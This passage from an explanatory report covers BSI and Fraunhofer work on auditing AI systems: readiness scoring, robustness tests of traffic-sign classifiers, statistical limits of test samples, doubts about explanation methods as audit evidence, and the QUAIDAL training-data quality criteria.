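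### Trade-offs and a strategy

The 2021 paper treats trade-offs as the main open problem. A more complex model can handle harder tasks but tends to be harder to explain and defend. Strong defences often lower performance on ordinary inputs. Using outside data saves money, but the data may contain backdoors. An auditor learns most from full access to the model and its data, which the owner may refuse to protect trade secrets.

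The group proposes that developers make the task easier to audit, for instance by restricting what the system has to handle and using a simpler model. The map service could read only speed limits, and only from its own cameras. The group also proposes that governments and companies invest in research on better metrics, stronger test attacks, realistic simulations and systems that combine different technologies.

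The work should begin with a few security-critical uses. Experience from these would show which criteria and tools are practical, and the useful ones would go into a modular toolbox for other uses. Technical guidelines and then standards would follow.

A company can start restricting the task immediately, but much of the market has moved towards broader tasks. "Towards Auditable AI Systems" predicted that tasks, models and datasets would become more complex. The housing benefit office's mail assistant accepts any text, which leaves very little room to restrict its input.

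### The Certification Readiness Matrix

The 2022 paper presents the Certification Readiness Matrix, a table that shows how far auditing has come. Each cell has a score for how well an auditor can examine one aspect of an AI system at one stage of its life cycle.

The rows are the life-cycle phases and the system's *embedding*, that is, how it fits into an organisation, a particular use and the physical world. The columns are seven technical aspects. The questions in this table are invented:

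| Column | What it means | A question about the map service |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including those specific to AI | Can an auditor test the model with prepared stickers? |
| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and property from harm | Can an auditor establish whether a wrong limit could cause an accident? |
| Performance | Results on relevant metrics | Can an auditor measure the share of correct readings? |
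| Robustness | Coping with natural variation, including situations that were not in the training data | Can an auditor test the model on snow-covered signs? |
| Interpretability and explainability | People's ability to understand how the system decides | Can an auditor check that the reading depends on the digits? |
| Traceability | Documentation and logs of decisions, data, models and operation | Can an auditor find out which photographs went into version 14? |
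| Risk management | Finding, ranking and reducing risks | Can an auditor follow how the provider rated the danger of stickers? |

The matrix classifies attacks under security and uses "robustness" only for natural variation, whereas AIC4 tests "model robustness" with deliberate attacks. Anyone applying a result from one document to the other needs to account for this difference.

Scores run from 0 (red), where an audit is impossible, to 10 (green), where a full audit is possible. Berghoff and colleagues limited the columns to matters they considered technical and objectively assessable. They left out bias, data protection and human oversight, though others could add columns for these.

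The authors designed and filled in the matrix after the workshop, so the speakers had not seen it. They scored the individual applications based on the ten talks and their own experience and intuition. No single talk covered every aspect. For each cell, they took the highest score from any talk and published the combined result.

Traceability, risk management and, to some extent, performance were the most ready for auditing, since auditors can largely adapt methods they already use. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work, and according to the whitepaper, breakthroughs that would allow full audits were unlikely in the near future. Under AIC4, too, an auditor can judge a risk register much more easily than a robustness test.

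### Two use cases compared

The BSI says the matrix was applied to the use cases from the workshop, but the paper prints only the combined scores. It omits the matrices for individual talks "to avoid possible misunderstandings", so readers cannot reproduce the scoring of any use case. They can still make a comparison in words from the summaries of the talks, which give the speakers' own opinions.

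One talk was about companies that develop or run AI for others. It recommended MLOps, an organised process for developing, releasing and monitoring machine-learning models, and presented Microsoft's scale for rating how mature a company's process is. Another talk covered biometric systems, such as face recognition at a border.

| Aspect | AI service provider with MLOps | Biometric system |
|---|---|---|
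| Traceability and risk management | Covered directly, for instance through audit trails and descriptions of datasets | Not discussed in the summary |
| Performance | Suitable indicators must already exist | Existing schemes set limits for the false acceptance rate, the share of impostors the system lets in |
| Security | Covered only if the provider adds acceptance criteria | Schemes require countermeasures against spoofing, but attacks on the model are not fully covered |
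| Explainability | Covered only through added criteria | The talk proposes checking which features the model uses |

The service provider would probably score well for traceability and the biometric system for performance, but neither is satisfactory on security. A face recognition system can have a very low false acceptance rate in tests with ordinary impostors and still let in someone wearing specially printed glasses.

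Taking the maximum hides such differences. Suppose, with invented scores, that the provider gets 9 for traceability and 4 for performance, and the biometric system gets 4 and 8. The combined matrix shows 9 and 8, although neither system reaches both. This is a fair answer to the paper's question of what was possible in principle, but it would be a poor guide for a buyer, who needs to know what is possible for one product.

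A third talk described an actual audit, in which TÜV Austria used its own catalogue to examine an app that looks for skin cancer and identified critical issues with private data and biased data. None of the matrix's seven columns covers either subject. The summary also presents the app as an example for a catalogue that so far covered only low-risk applications, which is surprising because the app might miss a melanoma.

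### What a score is worth

Berghoff and colleagues describe the scores as rough expert estimates that illustrate the method, and they warn readers not to overrate them. They planned to write scoring requirements for every cell within a year.

Without such requirements, two competent groups could easily disagree. For security in the training phase of the map service, one group might give a 7 because an auditor can repeat the experiment with yellow squares and count how often the backdoor works. Another might give a 2 because no test reliably finds a trigger that only the attacker knows. They agree on the facts, but the first group scored whether a test exists, and the second scored whether testing can reliably find a backdoor. The paper reports no trial in which separate groups scored the same system.

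A description for each level would help. For example, 3 could mean that a method exists in research papers, 6 that specialists can use it on some real systems, and 10 that it is standardised and its error rate is known. Two groups could then score the same five systems independently and compare their results cell by cell. Large differences would show which descriptions need revising.

Even a reliable score would measure only how well someone can examine a system. The traffic-sign classifier in the BSI's trial audit was easy to test under attack, and it failed. A system with a low score may be safe even though nobody can demonstrate it. The name "certification readiness" invites confusion, because a salesperson could present a score of 9 as "almost ready for certification". The whitepaper describes the matrix in a footnote as a conceptual aid that is not meant to be a certification scheme.

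Later research also distinguishes auditability from explainability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against set standards. By this definition, a system can be auditable without being explainable if documents, logs and access to data let outsiders examine it.

### A modular catalogue and toolbox

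On 7 June 2023, von Twickel presented the BSI's plans at a conference in Brussels held by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to his slides, some of the methods and tools needed to audit AI systems and implement the AI Act were still missing, and others did not yet work well enough in practice. The BSI had told the Bundestag much the same two weeks earlier.

The plan builds on the toolbox idea from 2021. The BSI wants a *modular requirement catalogue*, with general requirements and instructions for adapting them to a particular use, and an *audit toolbox*, with methods and software for checking them. Work on a general model of AI systems is meant to improve work on specific uses, and vice versa. The slides list healthcare, agriculture, biometrics, finance, mobility, language models and cloud services as fields that can contribute experience.

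The mobility project was the most advanced example. Its researchers looked for gaps in existing car standards and wrote 50 general requirements, some for whole systems and some for the AI component. Part of the list came from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

These requirements differ in how much adaptation they need. The worst-case error requirement from the trial audit was unusable until someone had chosen an attack and a threshold. The requirement that training, test and evaluation data be independent of each other needed no further specification. The auditors saw in the source code that the developers had split the data into three sets, judged that the sets appeared independent, and passed the system.

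That verdict is weaker than it looks. If a car's camera photographs the same sign twice within a second, one picture can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. The model has then practically seen the test picture during training, even though no file appears twice. It is unclear from the slides whether the auditors checked for this. A toolbox could usefully include a program that searches for near-duplicates.

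Choosing the traffic-sign assistant also limits what the trial can show. The researchers compared ten driving functions, including lane keeping and detecting other road users, by safety relevance, complexity, possible attacks, required resources and how far the results would generalise. They gave the most weight to whether tests were feasible, which is sensible for a first attempt. But success with an easy function is weak evidence that the same requirements work for a car that plans its own path.

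The slides also extend the matrix so that a team could fill in separate ones for different conditions of use, or for different years, and compare them. Scores could fall as well as rise, for example when researchers find an attack that defeats an accepted test. Consistent scoring matters even more for these comparisons than for a single matrix, because a change from 4 to 6 could otherwise mean only that a different person scored more generously.

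Von Twickel's list of open tasks included shared data, scenario databases, interfaces and simulations that would make audits comparable. Two laboratories that test the same car on different photographs of rain can reach different conclusions even if neither makes a mistake.

### The Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue

The BSI also worked with another Fraunhofer institute, the Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS). Computer & Automation's *A test catalog for the certification of AI* reported that the two wanted to develop a test catalogue within KI.NRW, the AI platform of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

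The IAIS catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), appeared in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. It addresses both developers and auditors. All ten authors belonged to IAIS or the University of Bonn, so it is not a BSI catalogue in the way AIC4 is.

It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the assessor first assesses how much protection the application needs, then analyses the risks, sets objectives and defines criteria for reaching them. The developer's measures follow, sorted by whether they concern the data, the AI component, its embedding or its operation. Finally, the assessor judges each risk area and dimension, then weighs the dimensions together.

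If a company uses AI to sort job applications, an assessor would probably find a high need for protection under fairness and go through that part in detail. For a camera that looks for scratches on car bodies, the fairness part could be very short, while reliability would matter more.

This order resembles the path from threat to evidence in the road-sign example, and it shows more explicitly than AIC4 how a risk leads to a criterion. The catalogue also covers fairness and data protection, which the BSI largely leaves to others. Its purpose differs from the matrix's because an assessor uses it to judge a particular application, and the application's auditability is only one risk area under transparency.

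IAIS has continued to work in this field. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) examined the trustworthiness of applications built on foundation models, the large general models behind today's chatbots. According to *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026), the project ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("Certified AI") promotes test criteria, methods and tools, and their standardisation.

### Later workshops and remaining gaps

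The BSI, the TÜV association and HHI planned their third workshop, the AI Forum, for 24 November 2022 in Berlin. Hochschulforum Digitalisierung's announcement, *AI Forum 2022* (2022), lists explainable AI as the main subject, with examples from medicine and health. Speaking in Brussels, von Twickel invited his audience to another joint workshop, on 10 November 2023, about the new challenges generative AI creates for audits. Fraunhofer HHI's web page *Evaluation of the Quality of AI Systems* mentions only the two joint whitepapers of 2021 and 2022.

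Some gaps have narrowed. The European standards body ETSI now has a specification, CABCA, for continuously auditing systems that keep changing. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes how CABCA turns legal requirements into measurable criteria, which the auditor monitors throughout the system's life. If the map service's accuracy drops because of LED signs, such monitoring could reveal it long before the next annual audit, but only if the criteria cover that kind of error.

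The BSI has also adopted the modular idea in its own catalogues. The consultancy usd's *A5* (2026) explains that the criteria published so far for the A5 draft form a baseline module independent of any particular technology or application.

Audit tools have developed more slowly. In a June 2024 press release from Fraunhofer IAIS, Poretschkin, who leads ZERTIFIZIERTE KI, still listed developing test tools and automated procedures as part of the work ahead. A year later, Verma and colleagues counted the lack of standardised audit tools and metrics among the main difficulties.

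The postponement of the AI Act has at least given everyone more time. In May 2022, Berghoff and colleagues thought auditors would need schemes, methods and tools for all relevant aspects within two to three years. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, more than five years after that paper.

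## Robustness tests and explanations as audit evidence

An auditor can examine a model itself, and not just the provider's records, by measuring how well it handles disturbed inputs or by studying explanations of its decisions. BSI specialists have tried both methods on traffic signs. The measurements give an auditor more usable evidence than the explanations, but their value depends heavily on how the testers chose the inputs.

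### The traffic-sign case study

BSI first investigated how far anyone can test an AI system's reliability in changing conditions in 2020, according to its *Automated driving as an AI application area*. Three BSI specialists and two researchers from the Zurich company LatticeFlow published the method and main results in *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021). They chose traffic signs because road conditions such as fog vary so much and can't be controlled, whereas the operator of a border control can fix the lighting and the distance to the camera.

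They used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of 39,209 photographs for training and 12,630 for testing, sorted into 43 classes of sign. On these they trained two networks:

- The "pre-trained" model is Inception-v3, a network that had already learned from a large general image collection. It takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and reads 99.0% of the unaltered test photographs correctly.
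- The "self-trained" model is a smaller network of similar design that learned only from the sign photographs. It takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and reads 97.4% correctly.

During training, the team randomly cropped the photographs, rotated them by up to 15 degrees, shifted their colours slightly and turned some grey. The training data for both models therefore included some of the distortions used later in the tests.

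The tests covered noise, changes to individual pixels, geometric changes such as rotation and blurring, and colour changes. One kind of pixel test allowed a few pixels to change by any amount, and the other allowed every pixel to change by less than a set amount.

The metric is the *robustness score*. A photograph counts as robust if the model labels it correctly under every variation in the range, for example every rotation of up to 15 degrees. The score is the share of robust photographs among those that the model labels correctly without distortion.

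This way of counting is strict, because if a program tries 200 positions for a sticker on one sign and the model misreads the sign in only one of them, the photograph counts as a failure. The score is generous in another respect, because it leaves out photographs that the model misread before any sticker was added. A model that recognises only half of all signs could still score 100%.

### What the tests found

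| Distortion | Self-trained | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian (random) noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness, whole image | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| A few pixels, any change | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| All pixels, small change | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| Brightness, different in each part of the image | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |

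An auditor who tested only hue, rotation and noise would have passed both models. Results for brightness depend heavily on how the change in brightness is defined. The pre-trained model keeps 96.6% of its readings when the whole image gets lighter or darker, but only 56.1% when some parts get lighter and others darker, as when the shadow of a tree falls across a sign.

The more accurate model is also not always the more robust one. The pre-trained model does worse with stickers and fails almost completely when the attacker may change every pixel slightly. Its larger input may contribute to this. In the linear example of an evasion attack, the attacker's advantage over random noise was the square root of the number of inputs, about 55 for the small images and 518 for the large ones. But the team accounted for the difference in resolution in the tests, so input size is at most part of the explanation.

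Berghoff and colleagues found that the scores depend partly on how the models were trained. The models cope best with distortions that were well represented in the training photographs or in the random changes made to them. The team therefore prefers repeated rounds of testing to a fixed test set. In each round, testers look for conditions in which the model fails, define new distortions based on them and test again.

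#### Combined distortions

A real road sign can be tilted, far away and badly lit all at once, so the team also tested pairs of distortions. In one case, the score was 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for scaling it, and 85.5% for both together.

Assuming the tests used the same photographs and ranges, combining shifting and scaling causes errors that neither causes alone. Shifting alone causes errors on 5.3% of the photographs and scaling alone on 7.0%, so together they account for at most 12.3%. The combined test causes errors on 14.5%, so at least 2.2% of the photographs fail only when both distortions occur. Rotation alone causes errors on 3.9%, blur alone on 3.1%, and the two combined on 6.5%, so the single distortions could account for all the errors in that test.

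Nobody can test every combination of distortions. The paper lists 18 basic ones, which give 153 pairs and 816 groups of three even if each distortion is tested at only one strength.

#### What the team concluded

The team considers such testing feasible and useful. It sees a standard set of basic tests as a good baseline and thinks tests designed for the particular use give more confidence. It calls the use of such brittle models in safety- or security-critical applications "audacious" and wants binding test criteria for those uses.

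It also notes that it trained the two models with very limited resources, and expects car manufacturers' models to be more robust on average. Later research supports some caution about applying one model's results to another. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) reports that two networks that researchers commonly attack, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, are significantly more susceptible than generic ones. An auditor therefore has to test the model the customer will use. Manufacturers can't assume that theirs is robust, either. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, still describe driver assistance systems based on neural networks as highly sensitive to noise and changes in lighting.

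### What a sample proves

Suppose an auditor tests a sign reader on 300 photographs and it makes no mistake. The true failure rate p could still be above zero, because the auditor may have been lucky. If each test is independent, the chance of 300 correct readings in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1%, this chance is 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result less likely. The auditor can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule from the mail assistant example, 3 divided by the number of tests, is a shortcut for this calculation. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and for 0.01% about 30,000. One failure in the 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

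Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on the use. A car that passes 100 speed limit signs a day could misread one every day and still meet that threshold.

The calculation only works under certain conditions, and an auditor has to check each of them.

**The tests must be independent.** If the 300 photographs are video frames of ten signs, 30 frames each, the model will probably read nearly all of a sign's frames correctly or nearly all of them wrongly. In the extreme case, the auditor has run only ten tests, and the upper limit is 26%.

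**The provider must report every test.** A model that fails on 1% of photographs has about a one in 20 chance of completing a 300-photograph test without an error. If the provider runs the test 20 times with new photographs, the chance of at least one error-free result rises to 63%, so the auditor needs the logs of all the runs.

The limit applies only if the inputs in operation resemble the sample, that is, if they are drawn in the same way as the 300 photographs. If the testers collected those in Bavaria in summer, the result gives no limit for photographs taken in snow in January, however large the sample.

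An attacker breaks this last condition on purpose. Suppose one in 10,000 possible sticker placements makes the model misread a certain sign. A test with 300 random placements has a 97% chance of finding none of them. An attacker with a copy of the model can try 50,000 random placements on a computer and has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then put the same sticker in the same place on every sign of that kind, and the attack may succeed nearly every time, even though the auditor's figure of "below 1%" was correct for random placements.

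The results for the pre-trained model point the same way. It scored 98.8% with random noise and 2.1% when every pixel could change in whichever direction did most harm. (The two tests need not have allowed changes of the same size, so the gap is not an exact measure of the attacker's advantage.)

A test of robustness against attackers has to include a search for failures. Finding one proves a weakness, but finding none shows only that this search, with this amount of computing time, was unsuccessful. Berghoff and colleagues looked mainly at random disturbances and expect that specialised attacks would reduce the scores further. They also note that attacks differ greatly in the effort they require, so not all of them are realistic in every use.

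### From a score to a verdict

The case study reported scores but set no pass mark. The next step was AIMobilityAuditPrep, the mobility project behind the 50 requirements and the trial audit. The BSI ran the project with TÜViT and the car parts supplier ZF. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), published on 15 December, presents the final results.

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff et al., 2023) explains how the team reached its verdicts. The team used the risk levels from the car industry's safety standard, which run from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well they can control it and how badly it could injure them. An auditor determines the level of a driving function, then selects the requirements that are highly recommended for that level. The team assumed level A for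 an assistant that only supplies speed limits to other systems.

For each requirement, the audit then has three steps:

1. Choose any missing parameters and give reasons for them.
2. Describe the test, or the documents and code to examine.
3. Compare the result with the requirement and give a "pass" or "fail".

The trial audit tested the worst-case error requirement with heavy rain as well as with an attack, and again required an accuracy above 90%. A program drew rain onto 2,580 photographs, and the classifier failed because it read only about 79% correctly. The sampling error is less than two percentage points, so chance can't explain the failure. The choice of parameters matters much more, because the same classifier might have passed with a threshold of 75% or lighter rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that the threshold and the rain intensity are only examples, and that in a real audit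 experts would have to justify them and judge whether the simulated drops resemble real rain.

Requiring written reasons for the threshold still improves on AIC4, where a provider can set its own threshold for a robustness test, because a reader can at least dispute a reason such as "at 90%, the driver will still notice most errors". But the paper leaves open whether the manufacturer or the auditor chooses the threshold.

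The 79% can't be compared with the robustness scores from the earlier study. It is the accuracy on one rainy version of each photograph, whereas in the robustness scores a photograph counts as a failure if the model misclassifies any variation of it. The team also trained this classifier, a common network called ResNet-18, without the random rotations and colour changes used in the earlier study.

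Both studies tested only classifiers, which receive an image of a sign and name its type. The BSI's page on automated driving describes an attack that such a test can't detect. Someone projects a traffic sign onto a wall or shows one on an electronic billboard, and the camera records it as it would a metal sign. A classifier that labels the picture "100" is correct, but the car must not obey the sign. To detect the fake, the system needs information about the surroundings, such as whether the sign is on a post beside the road. Alagarswamy and colleagues want later audits to cover more complete systems, real hardware and physical attacks. They consider physical attacks a larger threat than changes to image files.

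The BSI continued working with ZF and TÜViT in a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, which was due to run until September 2024, according to B2B Cyber Security. The BSI does not appear to have published the project's results. It had described the earlier AIMobilityAuditPrep as a first step towards a Technical Guideline, so for now manufacturers have a set of requirements and a demonstration, but no agreed criteria for passing.

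### What the BSI means by transparency

Auditors and customers also need information that no test provides, such as who trained the model and on what data. The BSI covers this in its *White paper Transparency of AI Systems* (2024). The German version appeared on 5 August 2024, according to the legal website datenrecht.ch, and the English version is dated 1 October.

*Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a slide presentation by a BSI official, quotes a one-sentence definition of transparency. It defines transparency as providing information about the whole life cycle of an AI system and about its ecosystem, which includes the provider and its development process. The definition names no particular technology, so the BSI does not have to revise it for every new kind of model.

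The purpose is to let people judge whether a system suits their needs, so different people need different information. A driver who uses the map service should know that a computer read the speed limit from a photograph and may have made a mistake. A car manufacturer needs the error rates in rain and darkness. An auditor needs the test logs and the exact version of the model, but a 200-page document containing them would be useless to the driver.

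The BSI expects transparency to strengthen trustworthiness and the protection of fundamental rights, and it relates the definition to the AI Act's transparency duties. It also warns that transparency could enable misuse and new attacks. If the map company reveals which public model it retrained, a customer can look up that model's known weaknesses, but an attacker can use the public version to prepare an evasion attack. The company could give such details to the auditor in confidence and publish a summary, although customers would then depend on the auditor's judgement.

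One practical form of transparency is a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a product. Kühn's slides present a concept for such a list for AI systems, including its minimum content, which the BSI and partner agencies from the G7 states drew up. An auditor can check whether the list is complete by comparing it with the files on the server.

A transparent system can still be a bad one. A provider that publishes "27.2% of signs robust against a single sticker" has disclosed a serious weakness without fixing it.

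### Explaining a decision afterwards

Information about a model's development doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. In a decision tree with three questions, a person can follow the path from the input to the result. For large neural networks, researchers have developed methods that calculate an explanation after the decision, called a *post-hoc* explanation. These methods typically estimate how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. The field as a whole is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI).

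AIMobilityAuditPrep used an explanation method as audit evidence. One of its requirements is an explanation of the model's decisions, so that an auditor can compare the model with what its developers intended. For the sign classifier, the team required that a decision depend on the sign's symbol, colour or shape. It then applied Grad-CAM to 60 random photographs from each of the 43 classes. Grad-CAM colours the regions of an image that contributed most to the chosen label. The most important region was in the centre of the image, and the classifier passed.

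This pass is weak evidence. The benchmark photographs are cropped around the sign, so the centre nearly always contains it, and a coloured centre does not show that the model can tell a 3 from an 8. The team judged the explanation images by eye and set no numerical limit on the background's influence, although it mentions that an automatic test of this kind would be possible. The classifier that passed in the trial audit had also failed in the rain and under attack. An explanation can suggest that a model uses the right part of the image, but not that it will still do so when the image changes.

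### Why methods disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision, and a single method can give several. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note that researchers call this the *disagreement problem*. It can occur even when the calculations are correct, as an invented example shows.

A lender's model rejects any loan applicant who has missed a payment *or* has been in their job for less than six months. If an applicant meets both conditions, how much does each contribute to the rejection?

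| Method | Missed payment | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Take away one fact at a time and see whether the refusal disappears | 0 | 0 |
| Start with a flawless applicant and add one fact | 1 | 1 |
| Add the facts in every possible order and average their effects | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the first method, neither fact mattered, because the other was enough for a refusal. Under the second, each was fully responsible. The third, which is the idea behind the popular Shapley value methods, divides the responsibility equally. All three results are correct, but they answer slightly different questions, and an applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" could mean any of them.

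The choice of comparison can even reverse an explanation. Suppose a model adds 0.1 points to an applicant's score for every euro of monthly income, and an applicant earns €3,000. Compared with the average applicant, who earns €2,500, this income raised the score by 50 points. Compared with the average successful applicant, who earns €3,800, it lowered the score by 80 points. A letter to the applicant could therefore list income as either a strength or a weakness.

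Models that perform equally well can also differ in their explanations. *ICML 2025* (2025), a press release from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes research on systems that make correct predictions but give quite different reasons for them. It raises the concern that users could pick the explanation that fits the story they want to tell.

### Why the BSI doubts explanations in assessments

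The General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act both set requirements for AI systems, and people often recommend explainable AI (XAI) to check compliance. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, published on 6 January 2025, the BSI accepts that XAI is useful for research and for improving models in industry, but questions whether these methods can be used securely and reliably for assessments or consumer protection. The agency wrote the whitepaper for specialists, partly to warn those on committees that work out how to apply the AI Act.

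Silicon Saxony's *White paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published* (2025), a summary from an industry network, lists the disagreement problem and possible manipulation among the difficulties. Both are worse in an "adversarial context", where the giver and the recipient of an explanation have different interests. For example, a lender wants an explanation that causes no complaints, while a refused applicant wants to know whether a complaint would succeed. Similarly, an audited company wants to pass, and it can influence the explanations the auditor sees if it chooses the method, the settings or the examples.

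Auditors also usually have no correct answer to check an explanation against. A tester can compare a model's reading of a speed limit sign with the number on the sign, but an auditor could compare an explanation with the model's true reason only by already knowing that reason, which would make the explanation unnecessary.

These doubts are hard to reconcile with the BSI's earlier work. AIC4 has a criterion for testing explanations (EX-02), and BSI staff helped to write the AIMobilityAuditPrep requirement for them, which is highly recommended at all four risk levels. The project did rate that requirement as less testable than the worst-case error or the independence of datasets. An auditor can still make some use of explanations. If the coloured regions lie mostly on the background, the auditor has a good reason to investigate, but the auditor learns little if they lie on the sign, especially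 if the provider supplied the pictures.

### Explanations as a tool for finding errors

The incentives are different during development, because developers gain nothing by misleading themselves. *Nachvollziehbare KI* (Samek and Schmid, 2025) treats explanations as an engineering tool that can help correct a model. BIFOLD's *New Whitepaper on XAI* also mentions the insights developers gain for improving their systems.

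Accuracy on similar test photographs would not reveal that the classifier had learned to recognise 30 km/h signs by the houses behind them. A heat map that highlights roofs and windows would give the developers reason to suspect this, and they could check it in an afternoon by replacing the houses with fields in 500 photographs. If accuracy falls from 97% to 70%, they have confirmed the error and can collect photographs of 30 km/h signs in open country, retrain the model and repeat the test. If accuracy stays at 97%, the heat map was misleading.

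Developers can also find such errors without XAI. For the self-trained model in the traffic-sign study, Berghoff and colleagues compared the photographs that failed with those that passed. They found that the model was weak at recognizing the priority road sign in direct sunlight, at very low brightness, with objects in front of the sign and against similar backgrounds. This method requires many distorted photographs but no explanation of the model's decisions.

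Either method gives the developers a condition to test and a count of errors, and an auditor can use both. In the houses example, the auditor can put other signs in front of fields and count the misreadings without having to trust the heat map that gave the developers the idea.

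## QUAIDAL: from data-quality criteria to metrics

A sign classifier that relies on houses does so because of the photographs its developers chose before training. The BSI has a separate catalogue for this stage, QUAIDAL ("Quality Criteria for AI Training Data in the AI Lifecycle"). The agency published a first draft in German in the summer of 2025, and Silicon Saxony carried the announcement on 1 July.

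The BSI wants QUAIDAL to turn the AI Act's abstract data requirements into steps that a development team can carry out and document. The catalogue is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, but anyone who plans, develops or reviews training data can use it. AIC4 also has criteria for data quality, but providers have to choose the metrics themselves. The QUAIDAL draft contains 143 metrics and methods.

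### What the AI Act requires of data

Article 10 of the AI Act covers three kinds of data for high-risk systems. Developers use training data to set the model's weights, validation data to compare versions, and test data for the final check. Article 10(3) requires all three to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose.

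heise online's *Data quality* gives a shorter version, "relevant, representative, accurate and complete". Under that version, a single wrong label among a million would break the law. The Act's qualifiers give providers more room, but the Act contains no figure for "sufficiently", so someone has to decide what is sufficient for each system.

Providers also have to look for harmful biases, take measures against them and document their data. VDE, a German engineering association, lists the origin, scope and characteristics of each dataset, the labelling and cleaning procedures, and the tracking of versions. (VDE assigns this paperwork to "deployers", the organisations that use a system. Under the Act it is the provider's job.)

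Data protection law often applies to the same records. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of practitioners' difficulties, compares data-quality terms with provisions in the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act promotes completeness to prevent biased or inaccurate results, while the GDPR limits personal data to what is adequate and relevant for the purpose. A provider that records applicants' ages to check for bias may therefore have to justify holding that information.

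### The four levels

The BSI based QUAIDAL on existing standards. It starts with ten criteria, including representativeness and diversity, and divides each into more concrete parts:

| Level | What it contains | Example: a system that sorts job applications |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | An abstract quality | The training data represent future applicants |
| Building block | A concrete part of that quality | Coverage of subgroups |
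| Measure | Something the team does | Compare each group's share of the records with its share of applicants, and correct large gaps |
| Metric or method | A calculation or procedure | Difference between the two shares |

The entries in the last column are illustrative and follow heise online's account of how providers can achieve representativeness under the catalogue. In that account, providers should record as many relevant characteristics as possible, weight subgroups deliberately, collect enough data to cover rare combinations, and find and reduce systematic imbalances.

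Each criterion has about 14 metrics or methods on average. The BSI needs methods as well as metrics because a program can measure only some aspects of quality. *Glossar zur Datenqualität*, a German glossary of data quality for AI, explains that only experts can judge the others. For example, a program can count the empty fields in a job application, but someone who knows the job has to decide whether an application from 2009 is still relevant.

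The BSI also released the draft in two machine-readable repositories on GitHub. A company could load the catalogue into its own software and link each result to a metric and a dataset version. An auditor could then quickly list the metrics that have no result, but would still have to check whether the existing results are correct.

### Representativeness in numbers

Suppose a company trains its recruitment system on 10,000 earlier applications, 500 of them from people over 55. It expects this group to make up 20% of future applicants. The metric is the difference between the two shares:

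|500 / 10,000 − 20%| = |5% − 20%| = 15 percentage points

Chance can't explain this gap. In a random sample of 10,000 expected applicants, the share would usually be within 0.8 points of 20%.

Dividing the two shares instead of subtracting them can lead to a very different verdict, as three groups from the same dataset show:

| Group | Share of expected applicants | Records | Difference | Ratio |
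|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | 20% | 500 | 15 points | 0.25 |
| Women | 50% | 4,600 | 4 points | 0.92 |
| People with a foreign vocational qualification | 1% | 0 | 1 point | 0 |

If the company allows a difference of two points, it has to correct the share of women but can ignore the third group, which has no records. If it instead requires a ratio of at least 0.8, it can accept the share of women but has to find records for the third group. A provider that can choose the metric after seeing the results can therefore often decide whether its data passes.

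#### Four ways to close the gap

The company can bring the gap for older applicants down to zero in several ways:

| What the company does | Records afterwards | Different applicants over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Collects 1,875 more applications from people over 55 | 11,875 | 2,375 |
| Copies the 500 existing ones until it has 2,375 | 11,875 | 500 |
| Deletes 7,500 applications from younger people | 2,500 | 500 |
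| Counts each older applicant four times as heavily, and each younger one 0.84 times | 10,000 | 500 |

Only the first option gives the model data from additional older people. A metric for duplicates would detect the copying but not the weighting. Weighting is a legitimate method that the BSI includes, but an auditor should also ask how many different people make up a share.

Improving one metric can make another worse. Suppose 200 of the original 500 older applicants left a field empty, but only 300 of the 9,500 younger ones did. If the company deletes all incomplete applications, completeness rises to 100%, but the share of older applicants falls from 5% to 3.2%. According to the glossary, ratings for different aspects of data quality can depend on each other.

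#### Choosing the target population

The 20% figure depends on which population the company chooses as its target. If the company sells the system to a software firm where 8% of applicants are over 55, the gap is three points, but it is 30 points for a bus company where 35% are over 55. The company could also use its past applicants as the target population, and the gap would disappear because 5% of them were over 55. But if job advertisements had put older people off, the company would be using an artificially low share as its standard.

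It also has to choose which characteristics to compare. Recording as many as possible, as the BSI recommends, soon leaves very few applications in each combination. Three characteristics with five categories each give 125 combinations, with an average of 80 applications in each. Six give 15,625 combinations, which is more than the number of applications, so many must be empty.

#### Choosing an acceptable gap

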